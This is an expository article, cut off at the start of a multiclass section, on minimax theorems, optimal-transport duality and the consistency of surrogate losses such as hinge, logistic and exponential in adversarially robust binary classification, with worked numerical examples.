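# Minimax theorems and the calibration of surrogate losses in adversarially robust classification

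## Robust classification, surrogate losses and the game between learner and adversary

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or the name of a sign for a photograph of a road. Neural networks do this well on ordinary inputs but often badly on inputs that someone has deliberately altered, even very slightly. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, mention a yellow sticker that makes a network misread a stop sign. Robust classification is the study of classifiers that keep working when an adversary may alter every input within a fixed limit. The usual way to obtain one is adversarial training, which looks for damaging alterations of the training inputs and adjusts the network to do better on the altered inputs.

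Adversarial training lowers a smoother quantity than the number of errors, such as the cross-entropy, in the hope that the errors go down as well. In the early 2000s, statisticians worked out a solid theory that supports this hope when there is no adversary, but its central step fails when there is one. To find out what remains true, researchers needed tools from game theory and from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another.

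### Errors with and without an adversary

Each example has an input x in d-dimensional space and a label, −1 or +1. P1(S) is the probability that an example has label +1 and an input in the region S, and P0(S) is the same probability for label −1. The sum P = P0 + P1 is the distribution of inputs over both labels. The conditional probability of label +1 given x is η(x), formally the density of P1 with respect to P.

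The learner chooses a score function f, and the classifier predicts +1 where f(x) > 0 and −1 elsewhere. What happens at a score of exactly zero is arbitrary, but somebody has to fix it. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, object to earlier papers that counted a zero score as an error under either label, because results can turn on that choice. With the convention above, the error of f is

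R(f) = ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ 0} dP1(x) + ∫ 1{f(x) > 0} dP0(x),

where 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first integral collects the positive examples that f gets wrong, the second the negative ones.

Now let an adversary move each input by at most ε, the budget, in some fixed norm. The adversary knows f and knows the true label. A positive example then counts as an error as soon as the ball of radius ε around it contains a single point with a score of zero or less. This gives the adversarial error:

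R^ε(f) = ∫ sup_{‖h‖≤ε} 1{f(x+h) ≤ 0} dP1(x) + ∫ sup_{‖h‖≤ε} 1{f(x+h) > 0} dP0(x).

An adversarial Bayes classifier has the smallest adversarial error of all measurable classifiers. At ε = 0 this is the ordinary Bayes classifier, which predicts +1 where η(x) > 1/2 and −1 where η(x) < 1/2. For positive ε there is no such formula, and even showing that a best classifier exists requires a proof. Several groups have done this under suitable assumptions, including Pydi and Jog (2022) in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*.

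The integrals need some care because, in two or more dimensions, taking the supremum of a Borel function over a ball can produce a function that is not Borel measurable, as Pydi and Jog showed with a counterexample. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that the result is always measurable in a slightly wider sense, which is enough to integrate it.

### Replacing the zero-one loss

The error is called the zero-one loss because it is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Almost nobody minimizes it directly. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent, which moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss, cannot find such a direction. Minimizing the loss then requires a combinatorial search over labellings of the training data. Frank and Niles-Weed cite a 2003 result by Ben-David and colleagues that this search is NP-hard in general, which means that no one knows an algorithm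 that is fast on all instances.

In practice the learner uses a surrogate loss φ, a function of the margin y·f(x), that is, of the label times the score. A large positive margin means a confident correct prediction and costs little. The assumptions on φ are mild: it is continuous, non-negative and non-increasing, and it tends to 0 as the margin grows. The adversarial surrogate risk is

R^ε_φ(f) = ∫ sup_{‖h‖≤ε} φ(f(x+h)) dP1(x) + ∫ sup_{‖h‖≤ε} φ(−f(x+h)) dP0(x).

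Because φ never increases, the adversary maximizes the loss by moving a positive example to the point in the ball with the lowest score and a negative example to the point with the highest score.

Convex losses have long been preferred because they can make training tractable. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) explains that if f is linear in its parameters and φ is convex, the expected loss is convex in the parameters, so efficient algorithms can find its minimum. A deep network is not linear in its parameters, so choosing a convex φ does not guarantee that the whole training problem is convex.

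One more quantity is necessary before the losses themselves. At a point where the label is +1 with probability η, a score of α has expected loss

C_φ(η, α) = ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α).

This is the conditional risk, and C*_φ(η) denotes its smallest value over all α. At η = 1/2 the two labels are equally likely, so the learner has no reason to prefer either.

| Loss | φ(α) | φ(0) | C*_φ(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
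| Hinge | max(0, 1 − α) | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−α)) | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 |
| Exponential | e^(−α) | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^α) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ > 0 | 1/(1 + e^(α−τ)) | 1/(1 + e^(−τ)), or 0.731 at τ = 1 | 1/2 |
| ρ-margin, ρ > 0 | min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ)) | 1 | 1/2 |

The logistic loss is the same as binary cross-entropy. If a network converts its score f into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) for the label +1, then the cross-entropy of a positive example is −ln p = ln(1 + e^(−f)).

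The last column follows from short calculations. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses are convex, and for a convex φ the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is never below φ(0). A score of zero achieves that value, so C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0), as Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) point out in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. For the sigmoid, φ(α) and φ(−α) always add up to 1, so their average is 1/2 at every score. For the shifted sigmoid, the average approaches 1/2 as the score goes to plus or minus infinity but never reaches it. For the ρ-margin loss, a score of ρ achieves an average of 1/2, because the loss is 0 if the label is +1 and 1 if the label is −1.

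### The case without an adversary

The learner wants φ to be consistent. A loss is consistent for a distribution if, for every sequence of score functions whose surrogate risk tends to its minimum, the error also tends to its minimum. It is consistent outright if this holds for every distribution. When there is an adversary, the definition is the same, with R^ε_φ as the surrogate risk and R^ε as the error. The definition uses sequences because training produces them and because a minimizer may not exist among real-valued functions. For example, if η = 1, the exponential loss keeps falling as the score rises, and only a score of +∞ attains the minimum. For this reason the theory often allows infinite scores.

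At ε = 0 the surrogate risk has a very convenient form:

R_φ(f) = ∫ C_φ(η(x), f(x)) dP(x).

The integrand at x depends on f only through f(x), so the learner can minimize the integral by choosing the best score at each point separately. The minimum is ∫ C*_φ(η(x)) dP(x). The same method minimizes the error, giving ∫ min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) dP(x).

The surrogate risk can therefore be minimized by choosing the score at each point separately. Take the exponential loss at a point where the positive label has probability η = 0.7. The best score is ½ ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.42, with conditional risk 2√(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.917. The best score that predicts the wrong label is 0, with conditional risk 1. A wrong prediction here puts the conditional risk at least 0.083 above its minimum, so a sequence of score functions that approaches the minimal surrogate risk can keep making this mistake only on a set of points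 whose probability shrinks to zero. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if such a gap exists at every η other than 1/2, and they proved that this property is equivalent to consistency.

They showed that **a convex loss φ is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at 0 and φ′(0) < 0**. Sufficiency follows from the slope of C_φ(η, α) at α = 0, which is (2η − 1)φ′(0). If η > 1/2, this slope is negative, so a slightly positive score gives a lower value of C_φ than a score of zero, and by convexity every negative score is at least as bad as zero. The minimum is therefore at a positive score, which is the correct sign. The case η < 1/2 is symmetric.

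Bartlett and colleagues show why differentiability at zero matters with a loss that is strictly convex and decreasing but not calibrated: φ(α) = e^(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and e^(−α) for α > 0. Its slope at zero is −2 from the left and −1 from the right. At η = 0.6, the conditional risk therefore has slope −1.2 + 0.4 = −0.8 on the left of zero and −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2 on the right, so its minimum is at zero. Zero is the best score for every η between 1/3 and 2/3. The classifier predicts −1 throughout that range, so at η = 0.6 it errs 60% of the time, whereas predicting +1 would err 40% of the time.

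The hinge, logistic and exponential losses all pass the derivative test. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, gives a criterion that does not require convexity and that she had not found in earlier work: φ is consistent exactly when C*_φ(η) < φ(0) for every η other than 1/2. The other three losses in the table satisfy it. All six losses are therefore consistent without an adversary, and the choice among them depends on other things, such as ease of optimization.

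### Two nearby points

In one example, half of the probability is at x = 0, always with label +1, and the other half is at x = 1, always with label −1. At ε = 0, a score that is positive at 0 and negative at 1 gives zero error.

Let ε = 0.6. The adversary can now move the positive example anywhere in [−0.6, 0.6] and the negative example anywhere in [0.4, 1.6], so both can reach the point 0.5. If f(0.5) > 0, the adversary moves the negative example there and the classifier gets it wrong. If f(0.5) ≤ 0, the same happens to the positive example. Every classifier therefore has an adversarial error of at least 1/2. Predicting +1 everywhere achieves 1/2, and so does predicting −1 everywhere, so these two adversarial Bayes classifiers disagree at every point. Pydi and Jog note that, in general, the adversarial error can be zero only if the two classes lie at least 2ε apart.

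The surrogate risk runs into the same conflict. Looked at alone, the positive example wants high scores on all of [−0.6, 0.6], and with those its loss can be as close to 0 as one likes. The negative example alone wants very low scores on all of [0.4, 1.6]. Meunier and colleagues proved that this is always so: at any single point the smallest conditional risk is the same with the adversary as without, because the learner can give the whole ball one constant score. But the two balls overlap, and f has only one value at 0.5. If that value is c, the surrogate risk is at least

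½φ(c) + ½φ(−c) ≥ C*_φ(1/2).

Constant functions come arbitrarily close to this bound, so the minimum is C*_φ(1/2). It equals 1 for the hinge loss and 0.693 for the logistic loss, as listed in the last column of the table. Choosing the best score separately at each point gave the incorrect value 0.

The integrand of R^ε_φ at x generally depends on the values of f on the entire ε-ball around x, and the balls around any two inputs within 2ε of each other overlap. The integral therefore cannot be minimized separately at each x, as the classical proof of consistency requires.

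### The game

We can also view the same quantities as a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The learner picks f to minimize the risk, and the adversary picks the moves to maximize it. This view recovers a good part of what the overlap destroyed.

Formally, we can describe the adversary as choosing a distribution. A coupling of two distributions Q and Q′ is a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which x follows Q and x′ follows Q′. It describes a way to move the mass of Q onto Q′. The Wasserstein-∞ distance W∞(Q, Q′) is the maximum distance any mass travels under the coupling that minimizes this maximum. The Wasserstein-∞ ball of radius ε around Q contains all distributions obtainable from Q by moving every point at most ε.

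In the example, the adversary may move the positive half of the probability to 0.5, split it between −0.6 and 0.3, or spread it evenly over [−0.6, 0.6]. It may not place any of it at 0.7. The more familiar Wasserstein distances limit a kind of average distance and would allow a small amount at 0.7, so they do not fit an adversary with a fixed budget per input.

Frank and Niles-Weed proved that the two descriptions agree. For every Borel function g that is bounded below,

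∫ sup_{‖h‖≤ε} g(x+h) dQ(x) = sup_{W∞(Q,Q′)≤ε} ∫ g dQ′.

The right side cannot exceed the left, because a permitted plan moves x only within the ball around it, where g is at most its supremum over that ball. For the reverse inequality, we move each x to a point in its ball where g is arbitrarily close to that supremum, and let Q′ be the resulting distribution. The technical difficulty is choosing these points measurably. The adversary may also split the mass at a point, but gains nothing by doing so.

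The adversary applies this to each class separately, turning P1 into P1′ and P0 into P0′. Labels stay as they are. The surrogate risk becomes

R^ε_φ(f) = sup over P0′, P1′ of [ ∫ φ(f) dP1′ + ∫ φ(−f) dP0′ ],

and the expression in brackets is the payoff of the game.

The order of play matters, at least in principle. If the learner commits first, as with a deployed classifier, the adversary sees f and attacks it, and the learner's best result is the minimum of R^ε_φ. If the adversary commits first, the learner sees the moved distributions P0′ and P1′ and faces an ordinary classification problem. The learner can again work point by point, and its best result is ∫ C*_φ(η′(x)) dP′(x), where P′ = P0′ + P1′ and η′ is the conditional probability of label +1 after the move. The dual problem is to choose P0′ and P1′ to maximize this integral. A pair that solves it is called an optimal attack, and its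 conditional probability is written η*.

Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the learner-first number is at least as large as the adversary-first number. In some games it is strictly larger. For example, if two players each name a side of a coin, and one wins when the sides match and the other when they differ, whoever answers second, having heard the first answer, always wins. When the two orders give the same number, that number is the value of the game. A saddle point is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Pydi and Jog call this a pure Nash equilibrium.

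The two-point example has a saddle point under the zero-one loss, in which the adversary moves both examples to 0.5 and the learner predicts +1 everywhere. Every classifier errs half of the time against this attack, and no attack can raise this classifier's error above 1/2. The value of the game is therefore 1/2, and η* = 1/2 at 0.5, the only point with mass after the attack.

A classifier that is a best response to an optimal attack may still be a poor defence against other attacks. For example, the classifier that predicts +1 to the left of 0.5 and −1 from 0.5 onwards also errs half of the time against the attack at 0.5, which is the lowest error any classifier can achieve against that attack. But an adversary who knows this classifier can make it misclassify everything by moving the positive example to 0.6 and the negative one to 0.4. A learner who trains only against an optimal attack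 can end up with such a classifier.

Pydi and Jog proved that the game has a value when the payoff is the error itself. Training uses φ instead, which raises two questions. Does the game still have a value and a saddle point when φ replaces the zero-one loss? And does driving R^ε_φ(f) to its minimum also drive the adversarial error R^ε(f) to its minimum?

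## Whether the game keeps a value when the loss is replaced

Half of the answer is the earlier observation that moving second is never a disadvantage. It needs no convexity, no densities and no continuity. Write K for the payoff of the game,

K(f, P0′, P1′) = ∫ φ(f) dP1′ + ∫ φ(−f) dP0′.

For every score function f and every attack within the budget,

R^ε_φ(f) ≥ K(f, P0′, P1′) = ∫ C_φ(η′(x), f(x)) dP′(x) ≥ ∫ C*_φ(η′(x)) dP′(x).

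Both inequalities follow from the definitions. The leftmost term depends only on f and the rightmost only on the attack, so the learner-first number is at least as large as the adversary-first number, a result called weak duality.

Even without strong duality, any single attack gives a lower bound on the surrogate risk of every classifier, and any single score function gives an upper bound on the lowest achievable surrogate risk. Strong duality is the claim that these two bounds can meet.

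### A worked example

Suppose that label +1 occurs only at x = 1, with probability 0.6, and label −1 only at x = −1, with probability 0.4. If the adversary can move each example by at most ε = 1, it can place the positive example anywhere in [0, 2] and the negative one anywhere in [−2, 0], so 0 is the only point in both intervals.

Under the logistic loss, the constant score 0 has risk ln 2 ≈ 0.693, which is an upper bound on the minimal risk. For a lower bound, suppose the adversary moves all of the negative mass and 0.4 of the positive mass to 0, leaving the other 0.2 at x = 1. The labels at 0 are then equally likely, which contributes 0.8 × ln 2 ≈ 0.555. The mass at 1 contributes nothing because its label is certain. The minimal risk therefore lies between 0.555 and 0.693.

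Both sides can improve. If the adversary moves everything to 0, then η′ = 0.6 there. A learner who knows this picks the constant c that minimizes 0.6 ln(1 + e^(−c)) + 0.4 ln(1 + e^c). The derivative is zero when e^c = 1.5, so c = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405, and the risk is

0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 ≈ 0.673.

If the learner commits first to the constant score ln 1.5, moving the inputs doesn't change the score, and the adversarial surrogate risk is again 0.673. The upper and lower bounds are therefore equal, so the value of the game is 0.673. The constant score and the attack at 0 also form a saddle point, because neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

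The same attack works for the other losses, with a different constant score for each.

| Loss | Smallest best constant score | Loss on the positive example | Loss on the negative example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | any positive score | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Logistic | ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.673 |
| Exponential | ½ ln 1.5 ≈ 0.203 | 0.816 | 1.225 | 0.980 |
| Hinge | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
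| ρ-margin | ρ | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Sigmoid | +∞ | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

### From the zero-one loss to surrogate losses

Pydi and Jog's theorem for the zero-one loss came first. As Frank and Niles-Weed restate it, the theorem assumes that P0 and P1 have densities. The smallest adversarial error then equals the largest value of ∫ min(η′, 1 − η′) dP′ over the two Wasserstein-∞ balls, and some classifier and some attack achieve these values. Some optimal attack also moves each input to a single new point.

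Two point masses have no densities, so the example above falls outside this version. The restriction matters because with point masses an optimal attack may have to split the mass at a point. Put a positive example with probability 0.5 at 0, negative examples with probability 0.25 each at −2 and 2, and let ε = 1. To get the positive example right under attack, a classifier must predict +1 on all of [−1, 1], so the negative examples can move to −1 and 1 and both count as errors. Every classifier therefore has an adversarial error of at least 0.5. An adversary who commits first can also force an error of 0.5 by sending half of the positive mass to −1 and half to 1, where it meets equal amounts of negative mass. If the adversary may not split the mass, the positive example can meet only one of the negative examples, and the learner's error drops to 0.25.

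Splitting gains nothing against a known classifier, but for an adversary who commits first it can be worth half of the value.

In their paper on consistency, Frank and Niles-Weed removed the density assumption from the zero-one theorem and showed that a Borel classifier attains the minimum. Their theorem for surrogate losses, in the earlier paper, is just as general about the data. P0 and P1 may be any finite Borel measures on d-dimensional space. The usual assumptions on φ apply, except that φ may jump, as long as it takes the lower of the two values at any jump (lower semicontinuity). Under these assumptions they proved that

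min over f of R^ε_φ(f) = max over P0′, P1′ of ∫ C*_φ(η′(x)) dP′(x),

where the attacks range over the two Wasserstein-∞ balls of radius ε. Writing "min" and "max" is justified, because they also proved that a Borel score function attains the left side and that an optimal attack attains the right side. At ε = 0 the only permitted attack is to leave the data alone, and the equation becomes the classical formula for the minimal surrogate risk.

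The zero-one theorem needs its own proof because it is not a special case of the theorem for surrogates. The zero-one loss treats a score of zero as a prediction of −1, and neither candidate for φ reproduces this. If φ(α) is 1 for α ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise, a score of zero counts as an error under both labels, and φ is also not lower semicontinuous. If φ(α) is 1 only for α < 0, a score of zero is never an error, so the learner could achieve zero loss by scoring zero everywhere.

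Li and Telgarsky (2023) proved at about the same time that adversarial surrogate risks have a minimizer. According to Frank and Niles-Weed, Li and Telgarsky used a different method, constructing the minimizer from earlier results on adversarial Bayes classifiers, which also let them describe its structure.

### Why the optimal pair is a saddle point

Equal values alone do not determine which score function the learner should choose. Frank and Niles-Weed also gave a test for optimality, under which a score function f* minimizes R^ε_φ and an attack (P0*, P1*) solves the dual problem exactly when two conditions hold.

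1. The attack does the greatest possible damage to f* in each class: ∫ φ(f*) dP1* equals the integral of sup φ(f*(x+h)) over the original P1, and ∫ φ(−f*) dP0* equals the integral of sup φ(−f*(x+h)) over the original P0, with both suprema over ‖h‖ ≤ ε.
2. The score f*(x) is a best score for the attacked data: C_φ(η*(x), f*(x)) = C*_φ(η*(x)) at almost every x where the attacked data has mass.

These are called complementary slackness conditions, a name from linear programming. Adding the two equations in the first condition gives K(f*, P0*, P1*) = R^ε_φ(f*), the largest payoff any attack can achieve against f*, so the adversary cannot gain by changing the attack. Integrating the second condition gives K(f*, P0*, P1*) = ∫ C*_φ(η*) dP*, the smallest payoff any score function can reach against this attack, so the learner cannot gain by changing f*. Together, these two properties make (f*, P0*,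 P1*) a saddle point.

The converse follows from the chain of inequalities that gave weak duality. Insert an optimal f* and an optimal attack:

R^ε_φ(f*) ≥ K(f*, P0*, P1*) ≥ ∫ C*_φ(η*(x)) dP*(x).

By strong duality, the two ends of the chain are equal, so both inequalities are equalities. The first is the sum of one inequality per class, so equality must hold for each class. The second holds because one integrand is always at least as large as the other, so equal integrals imply that the integrands are equal almost everywhere.

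This argument does not depend on how f* and the attack are related, so any minimizer forms a saddle point with any optimal attack. The players therefore do not have to coordinate on one equilibrium, as they would in many games with several equilibria.

The first condition also excludes the bad defence from the introduction. That classifier was a best response to the attack at 0.5 and satisfied the counterpart of the second condition, but it got everything wrong once the adversary changed the attack. In the new example, many logistic score functions satisfy both conditions. A function does so if it equals ln 1.5 at 0, is at least ln 1.5 on (0, 2], and is at most ln 1.5 on [−2, 0).

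Frank works out a case with continuous data, in which the two classes are equally likely and normally distributed with the same variance. Her optimal attack shifts each class by ε towards the other, as long as the means are more than 2ε apart. If the means are −1 and 1, the variance is 1 and ε = 0.5, the attacked classes have means −0.5 and 0.5, and the best logistic score against them is f*(x) = x. This score increases with x, so the worst move for a positive example is always 0.5 to the left and for a negative example 0.5 to the right. The attack makes these moves, so both conditions hold. The adversary raises the smallest achievable error from about 16% to about 31% and halves the slope of the best logistic score, which would otherwise be 2x.

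### How the proof works

Standard minimax theorems need a payoff that is convex in the minimizing player's choice and concave in the maximizing player's. The payoff K is linear in the attack, and therefore concave, but it is convex in f only when φ is convex, and the sigmoid and ρ-margin losses are not. Frank and Niles-Weed solved this problem by enlarging the learner's options until the problem became convex, then showing that the learner gains nothing from the extra options.

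A score function enters the risk only through the two functions φ(f) and φ(−f). The enlarged problem replaces them with two free functions, h1 and h0, and minimizes

Θ(h0, h1) = ∫ sup_{‖z‖≤ε} h1(x+z) dP1(x) + ∫ sup_{‖z‖≤ε} h0(x+z) dP0(x).

Without a constraint the learner would set both to zero. The constraint is that h0 and h1 are non-negative and that, at every x and for every η between 0 and 1,

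η h1(x) + (1 − η) h0(x) ≥ C*_φ(η).

Every score function satisfies this, because C*_φ(η) is by definition the smallest value such an average can take. The constraint is linear in (h0, h1) and the supremum is a convex operation, so the enlarged problem is convex for any shape of φ.

For the exponential loss, the constraint amounts to h0(x)h1(x) ≥ 1. The pairs that come from actual scores, (e^α, e^(−α)), are exactly those with product 1, so the enlargement adds only worse pairs. For the ρ-margin loss, however, the constraint amounts to h0(x) + h1(x) ≥ 1, which admits the pair (½, ½). No score produces that pair; a score of zero gives a loss of 1 under each label. Choosing between the scores ρ and −ρ by a coin flip would produce it on average, which hints at the link with randomized classifiers discussed in a later section. For such losses, it is not obvious that the enlargement leaves the minimum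 unchanged.

The Fenchel–Rockafellar duality theorem equates the minimum of a sum of two convex functionals with the maximum of a concave expression in their conjugates, and guarantees that the maximum is attained. Frank and Niles-Weed applied it to Θ and to a functional that is 0 when the constraint holds and +∞ when it fails. They first assumed that the data lies in a bounded region and that h0 and h1 are continuous. By the Riesz representation theorem, the dual variables are then a pair of measures, which are P0′ and P1′.

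The conjugate of Θ involves, for the positive class, the supremum over continuous h1 of

∫ h1 dP1′ − ∫ sup_{‖z‖≤ε} h1(x+z) dP1(x).

If P1′ lies in the Wasserstein-∞ ball of radius ε around P1, this difference is never positive, and h1 = 0 makes it zero. If P1′ lies outside the ball, some h1 makes the difference positive, and scaling up that h1 makes it arbitrarily large. The conjugate is therefore 0 inside the ball and +∞ outside, so the restriction on the adversary follows from the calculation. The conjugate of the constraint gives the objective, ∫ C*_φ(η′) dP′. The minimum of the enlarged problem then equals the maximum of the dual problem, and an optimal attack exists.

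Extending the result from bounded regions to the whole space takes some extra work, because the dual of the bounded continuous functions on an unbounded region contains more than measures. Restricting to functions that vanish at infinity does not help, since such functions violate the constraint far enough out. Frank and Niles-Weed kept only the data inside a ball of radius n, applied the result for bounded regions, and let n grow.

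**The function η̂.** The remaining step is to find a score function that does as well as the best pair (h0, h1). The natural candidate is the best score for η*, the conditional probability after an optimal attack, but η* is defined only where the attacked data has mass. In the worked example, all of that mass is at the point 0, while the adversary could exploit bad scores anywhere in [−2, 2].

The exponential loss fills the gap. For this loss C*(η) = 2√(η(1−η)), which is smooth and strictly concave. If a permitted pair (h0, h1) meets the constraint with equality at some η strictly between 0 and 1, the line η h1 + (1 − η) h0 touches the curve C* from above there, and so it has the same slope. Its height and its slope determine both numbers:

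h1 = √((1 − η)/η) and h0 = √(η/(1 − η)).

These are e^(−α) and e^α for the score α = ½ ln(η/(1−η)), so the pair comes from an actual score. Frank and Niles-Weed also use this rigidity to prove that a best pair exists, by extracting a limit from a sequence of ever better pairs.

Given a best pair, they lower h0 at every x to the smallest value that the constraint allows, which cannot raise Θ. For the exponential loss that value is 1/h1(x). Now equality holds for some η at every x, including points where the attacked data has no mass, and solving for it gives

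η̂(x) = 1/(1 + h1(x)²).

This function agrees with η* wherever η* has a meaning. In the worked example the constant η̂ = 0.6 will do.

Because the best exponential score is strictly increasing in η̂, the first slackness condition for the exponential loss implies that an optimal attack sends almost every positive example to a point in its ball where η̂ is smallest, and almost every negative example to a point where η̂ is largest. This description doesn't involve the exponential function, which is why the rest of the proof works for every φ.

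**Any other loss.** For a given φ, let α_φ(η) be the smallest score that minimizes C_φ(η, α), and set f*(x) = α_φ(η̂(x)). The function α_φ never decreases. To see this, write

C_φ(η₂, α) = C_φ(η₁, α) + (η₂ − η₁)(φ(α) − φ(−α)).

When η₂ > η₁, the added term is non-increasing in α, so it can only favour higher scores. Within a ball, φ(f*(x)) is therefore highest where η̂ is lowest, which is where the attack puts the positive examples. The same reasoning applies to the negative examples, so the first slackness condition holds. The second holds because f* is a best score by construction. Hence f* and the same attack are both optimal for φ, and the enlarged problem has the same minimum as the original.

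The argument does not require φ to be convex. The adversary's objective depends on φ only through C*_φ, which is concave for every φ because it is a minimum of functions that are linear in η. On the learner's side, the last step requires only that φ be non-increasing.

### Infinite scores and restricted classes

The sigmoid row of the table contains a score of +∞. In the example, a constant score c has an adversarial sigmoid risk of 0.4 + 0.2/(1 + e^c), which is about 0.4013 at c = 5 and approaches 0.4 as c grows, without reaching it. Real-valued scores can therefore get arbitrarily close to the value, but a saddle point needs an infinite score. The logistic and exponential losses need infinite scores only where a label is certain, as in the example when ε = 0.5 and the two balls no longer meet.

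Frank and Niles-Weed showed that, for continuous φ, allowing infinite scores does not lower the infimum of R^ε_φ. The value is therefore the same with or without infinite scores, but whether a minimizer exists can depend on allowing them.

A more serious practical limit is that these theorems let the learner choose any measurable function, while a network with a fixed architecture can represent only some of them. If the learner in the worked example may use only functions of the form f(x) = wx, the score at 0 is always 0, and the lowest adversarial logistic risk rises from 0.673 to 0.693.

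Restricting the learner's class can also leave the game without a value. Suppose there is a single positive example at 0, ε = 1, and the learner must choose between two score functions. One is −1 at x = 1 and +1 everywhere else, and the other is −1 at x = −1 and +1 everywhere else. If the learner commits first, the adversary moves the example to the point where the chosen function is −1, and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e) ≈ 1.313 for either choice. If the adversary commits first, its best plan is to move half of the mass to each of these two points, and the loss is only about 0.813. A learner with access to all measurable functions could make the loss arbitrarily close to 0 in either order.

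Weak duality still holds in such cases, so the value for all measurable functions remains a lower bound for any class of functions. The theorem does not establish whether a particular class of networks comes close to that bound. The proof also relies on a single number η to describe the label probabilities at a point, so problems with more than two labels need different arguments.

### Attacks that serve several losses

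The proof also shows that every attack that is optimal for the exponential loss is optimal for every other loss covered by the theorem, so an adversary who commits first does not need to know which of these surrogates the learner has picked.

Not every loss can replace the exponential loss here. In the worked example, suppose the adversary moves an amount a of positive mass and b of negative mass to 0. The dual objective for the exponential loss is then 2√(ab), which is largest only when the adversary moves all the mass, at a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. For the hinge loss it is 2 min(a, b), which already reaches its maximum of 0.8 at a = b = 0.4. This smaller attack is optimal for the hinge and zero-one losses, but for the logistic loss it yields 0.555, below the maximum of 0.673.

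In the other direction, Frank proved that every optimal attack for φ is also optimal for the zero-one loss. She states the theorem with only the usual conditions on φ, but her proof uses a lemma that also assumes φ is consistent in the ordinary sense, without an adversary.

That assumption is necessary. A counterexample uses the inconsistent loss from the introduction, φ(α) = e^(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and e^(−α) for α > 0, for which zero is the best score whenever η lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Half of the probability is at x = −1, where η = 0.4, the other half is at x = 1, where η = 0.6, and ε = 1. Doing nothing is an optimal attack for φ, because it gives the dual objective its largest possible value, φ(0) = 1. It is not optimal for the zero-one loss, because it leaves an error of 0.4, while moving everything to x = 0 makes the labels equally likely and raises the error to 0.5.

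The dual problem depends on φ only through C*_φ, so Frank's proof replaces φ with another loss that has the same C*_φ but is strictly higher at negative scores than at zero and strictly lower at positive scores than at zero. The loss at a point then determines whether the score there is positive. By the first slackness condition, the attack moves a positive example to a point with the highest loss in its ball. If any point in the ball has a score of zero or less, the point it moves to does too. A corresponding argument covers negative examples, so the attack causes every error that any attack could cause against f*. Since the predictions of f* are also optimal for the attacked data, weak duality for the zero-one loss shows that the attack is optimal for that loss too.

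The sigmoid, the shifted sigmoid and the ρ-margin loss all have C*_φ(η) = min(η, 1 − η), the same function as the zero-one loss. Their games therefore have the same value as the zero-one game on every distribution, which is the smallest possible adversarial error. For the hinge loss, C*_φ(η) = 2 min(η, 1 − η), so the value of its game is always twice that error. These relationships do not guarantee that minimizing any of the four losses under attack also minimizes the adversarial error, because the theorems describe minimizers, while training produces sequences that only approach the minimum.

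### Transfer attacks and training

An alteration that fools one network often fools another trained for the same task, even if the attacker never had access to the second. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that their theorem helps explain these transfer attacks. A single optimal attack does the greatest possible damage to every minimizer of the adversarial surrogate risk, so adversarial examples may reflect the distribution of the data more than the particular model.

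This interpretation is not part of the theorem, though some of it can be made exact. Suppose a network g has an adversarial surrogate risk within δ of the minimum. Then g's loss under an optimal attack is at least the value of the game, and its loss under any attack is at most δ above that value. A single fixed attack is therefore nearly the worst possible for every nearly optimal network. The later proof of consistency relies heavily on an approximate form of slackness like this one.

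Trained networks may be far from the minimum over all measurable functions. Networks trained without an adversary also suffer from transfer attacks, but their training doesn't aim at this minimum. Practical attacks are found by searching for weaknesses in one particular network, and they need not resemble a solution of the dual problem. Frank and Niles-Weed describe computing optimal attacks as an open problem. Results by Jylhä (2014) imply that an optimal attack can send each input to a single new point if the data has a density and the norm is strictly convex, as the Euclidean norm is. Frank and Niles-Weed leave open whether this also holds for the maximum norm, which is common in practice and not strictly convex.

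They also suggest a different way to train. Standard adversarial training computes a fresh attack on the current network before each update, which takes a lot of computation. Since the game has a saddle point, an algorithm could instead carry both the network and the attack from one update to the next and improve them together, as methods for finite-dimensional minimax problems do. Wang and Chizat, among others, have proposed such algorithms. The minimax theorem gives these algorithms a well-defined target but does not guarantee that they reach it.

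## The value of the game for cross-entropy with several classes

A road-sign classifier has dozens of possible labels and is usually trained with cross-entropy over all of them. The duality proof for two labels does not cover this case because it relies on a single number η at each point.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) proves that the game still has a value for cross-entropy and for other losses that are convex in the predicted probabilities. Its theorem also expresses the value as a convex optimization problem, which a computer can solve for small data sets. According to the paper, earlier calculations of this kind with several labels used only the zero-one loss.

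### Soft classifiers

Let P_i(S) be the probability that an example has label i and an input in the region S. A soft classifier assigns each input x a probability vector p(x) = (p_1(x), …, p_K(x)). Networks usually produce this vector with the softmax function, which exponentiates K scores and divides each exponential by the sum of all K exponentials.

The cross-entropy of an example with label i is −ln p_i(x). The zero-one loss becomes 1 − p_i(x), the probability of error if the classifier draws its label from p(x). With two labels and p_1 = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), these are the logistic and sigmoid losses from the introduction.

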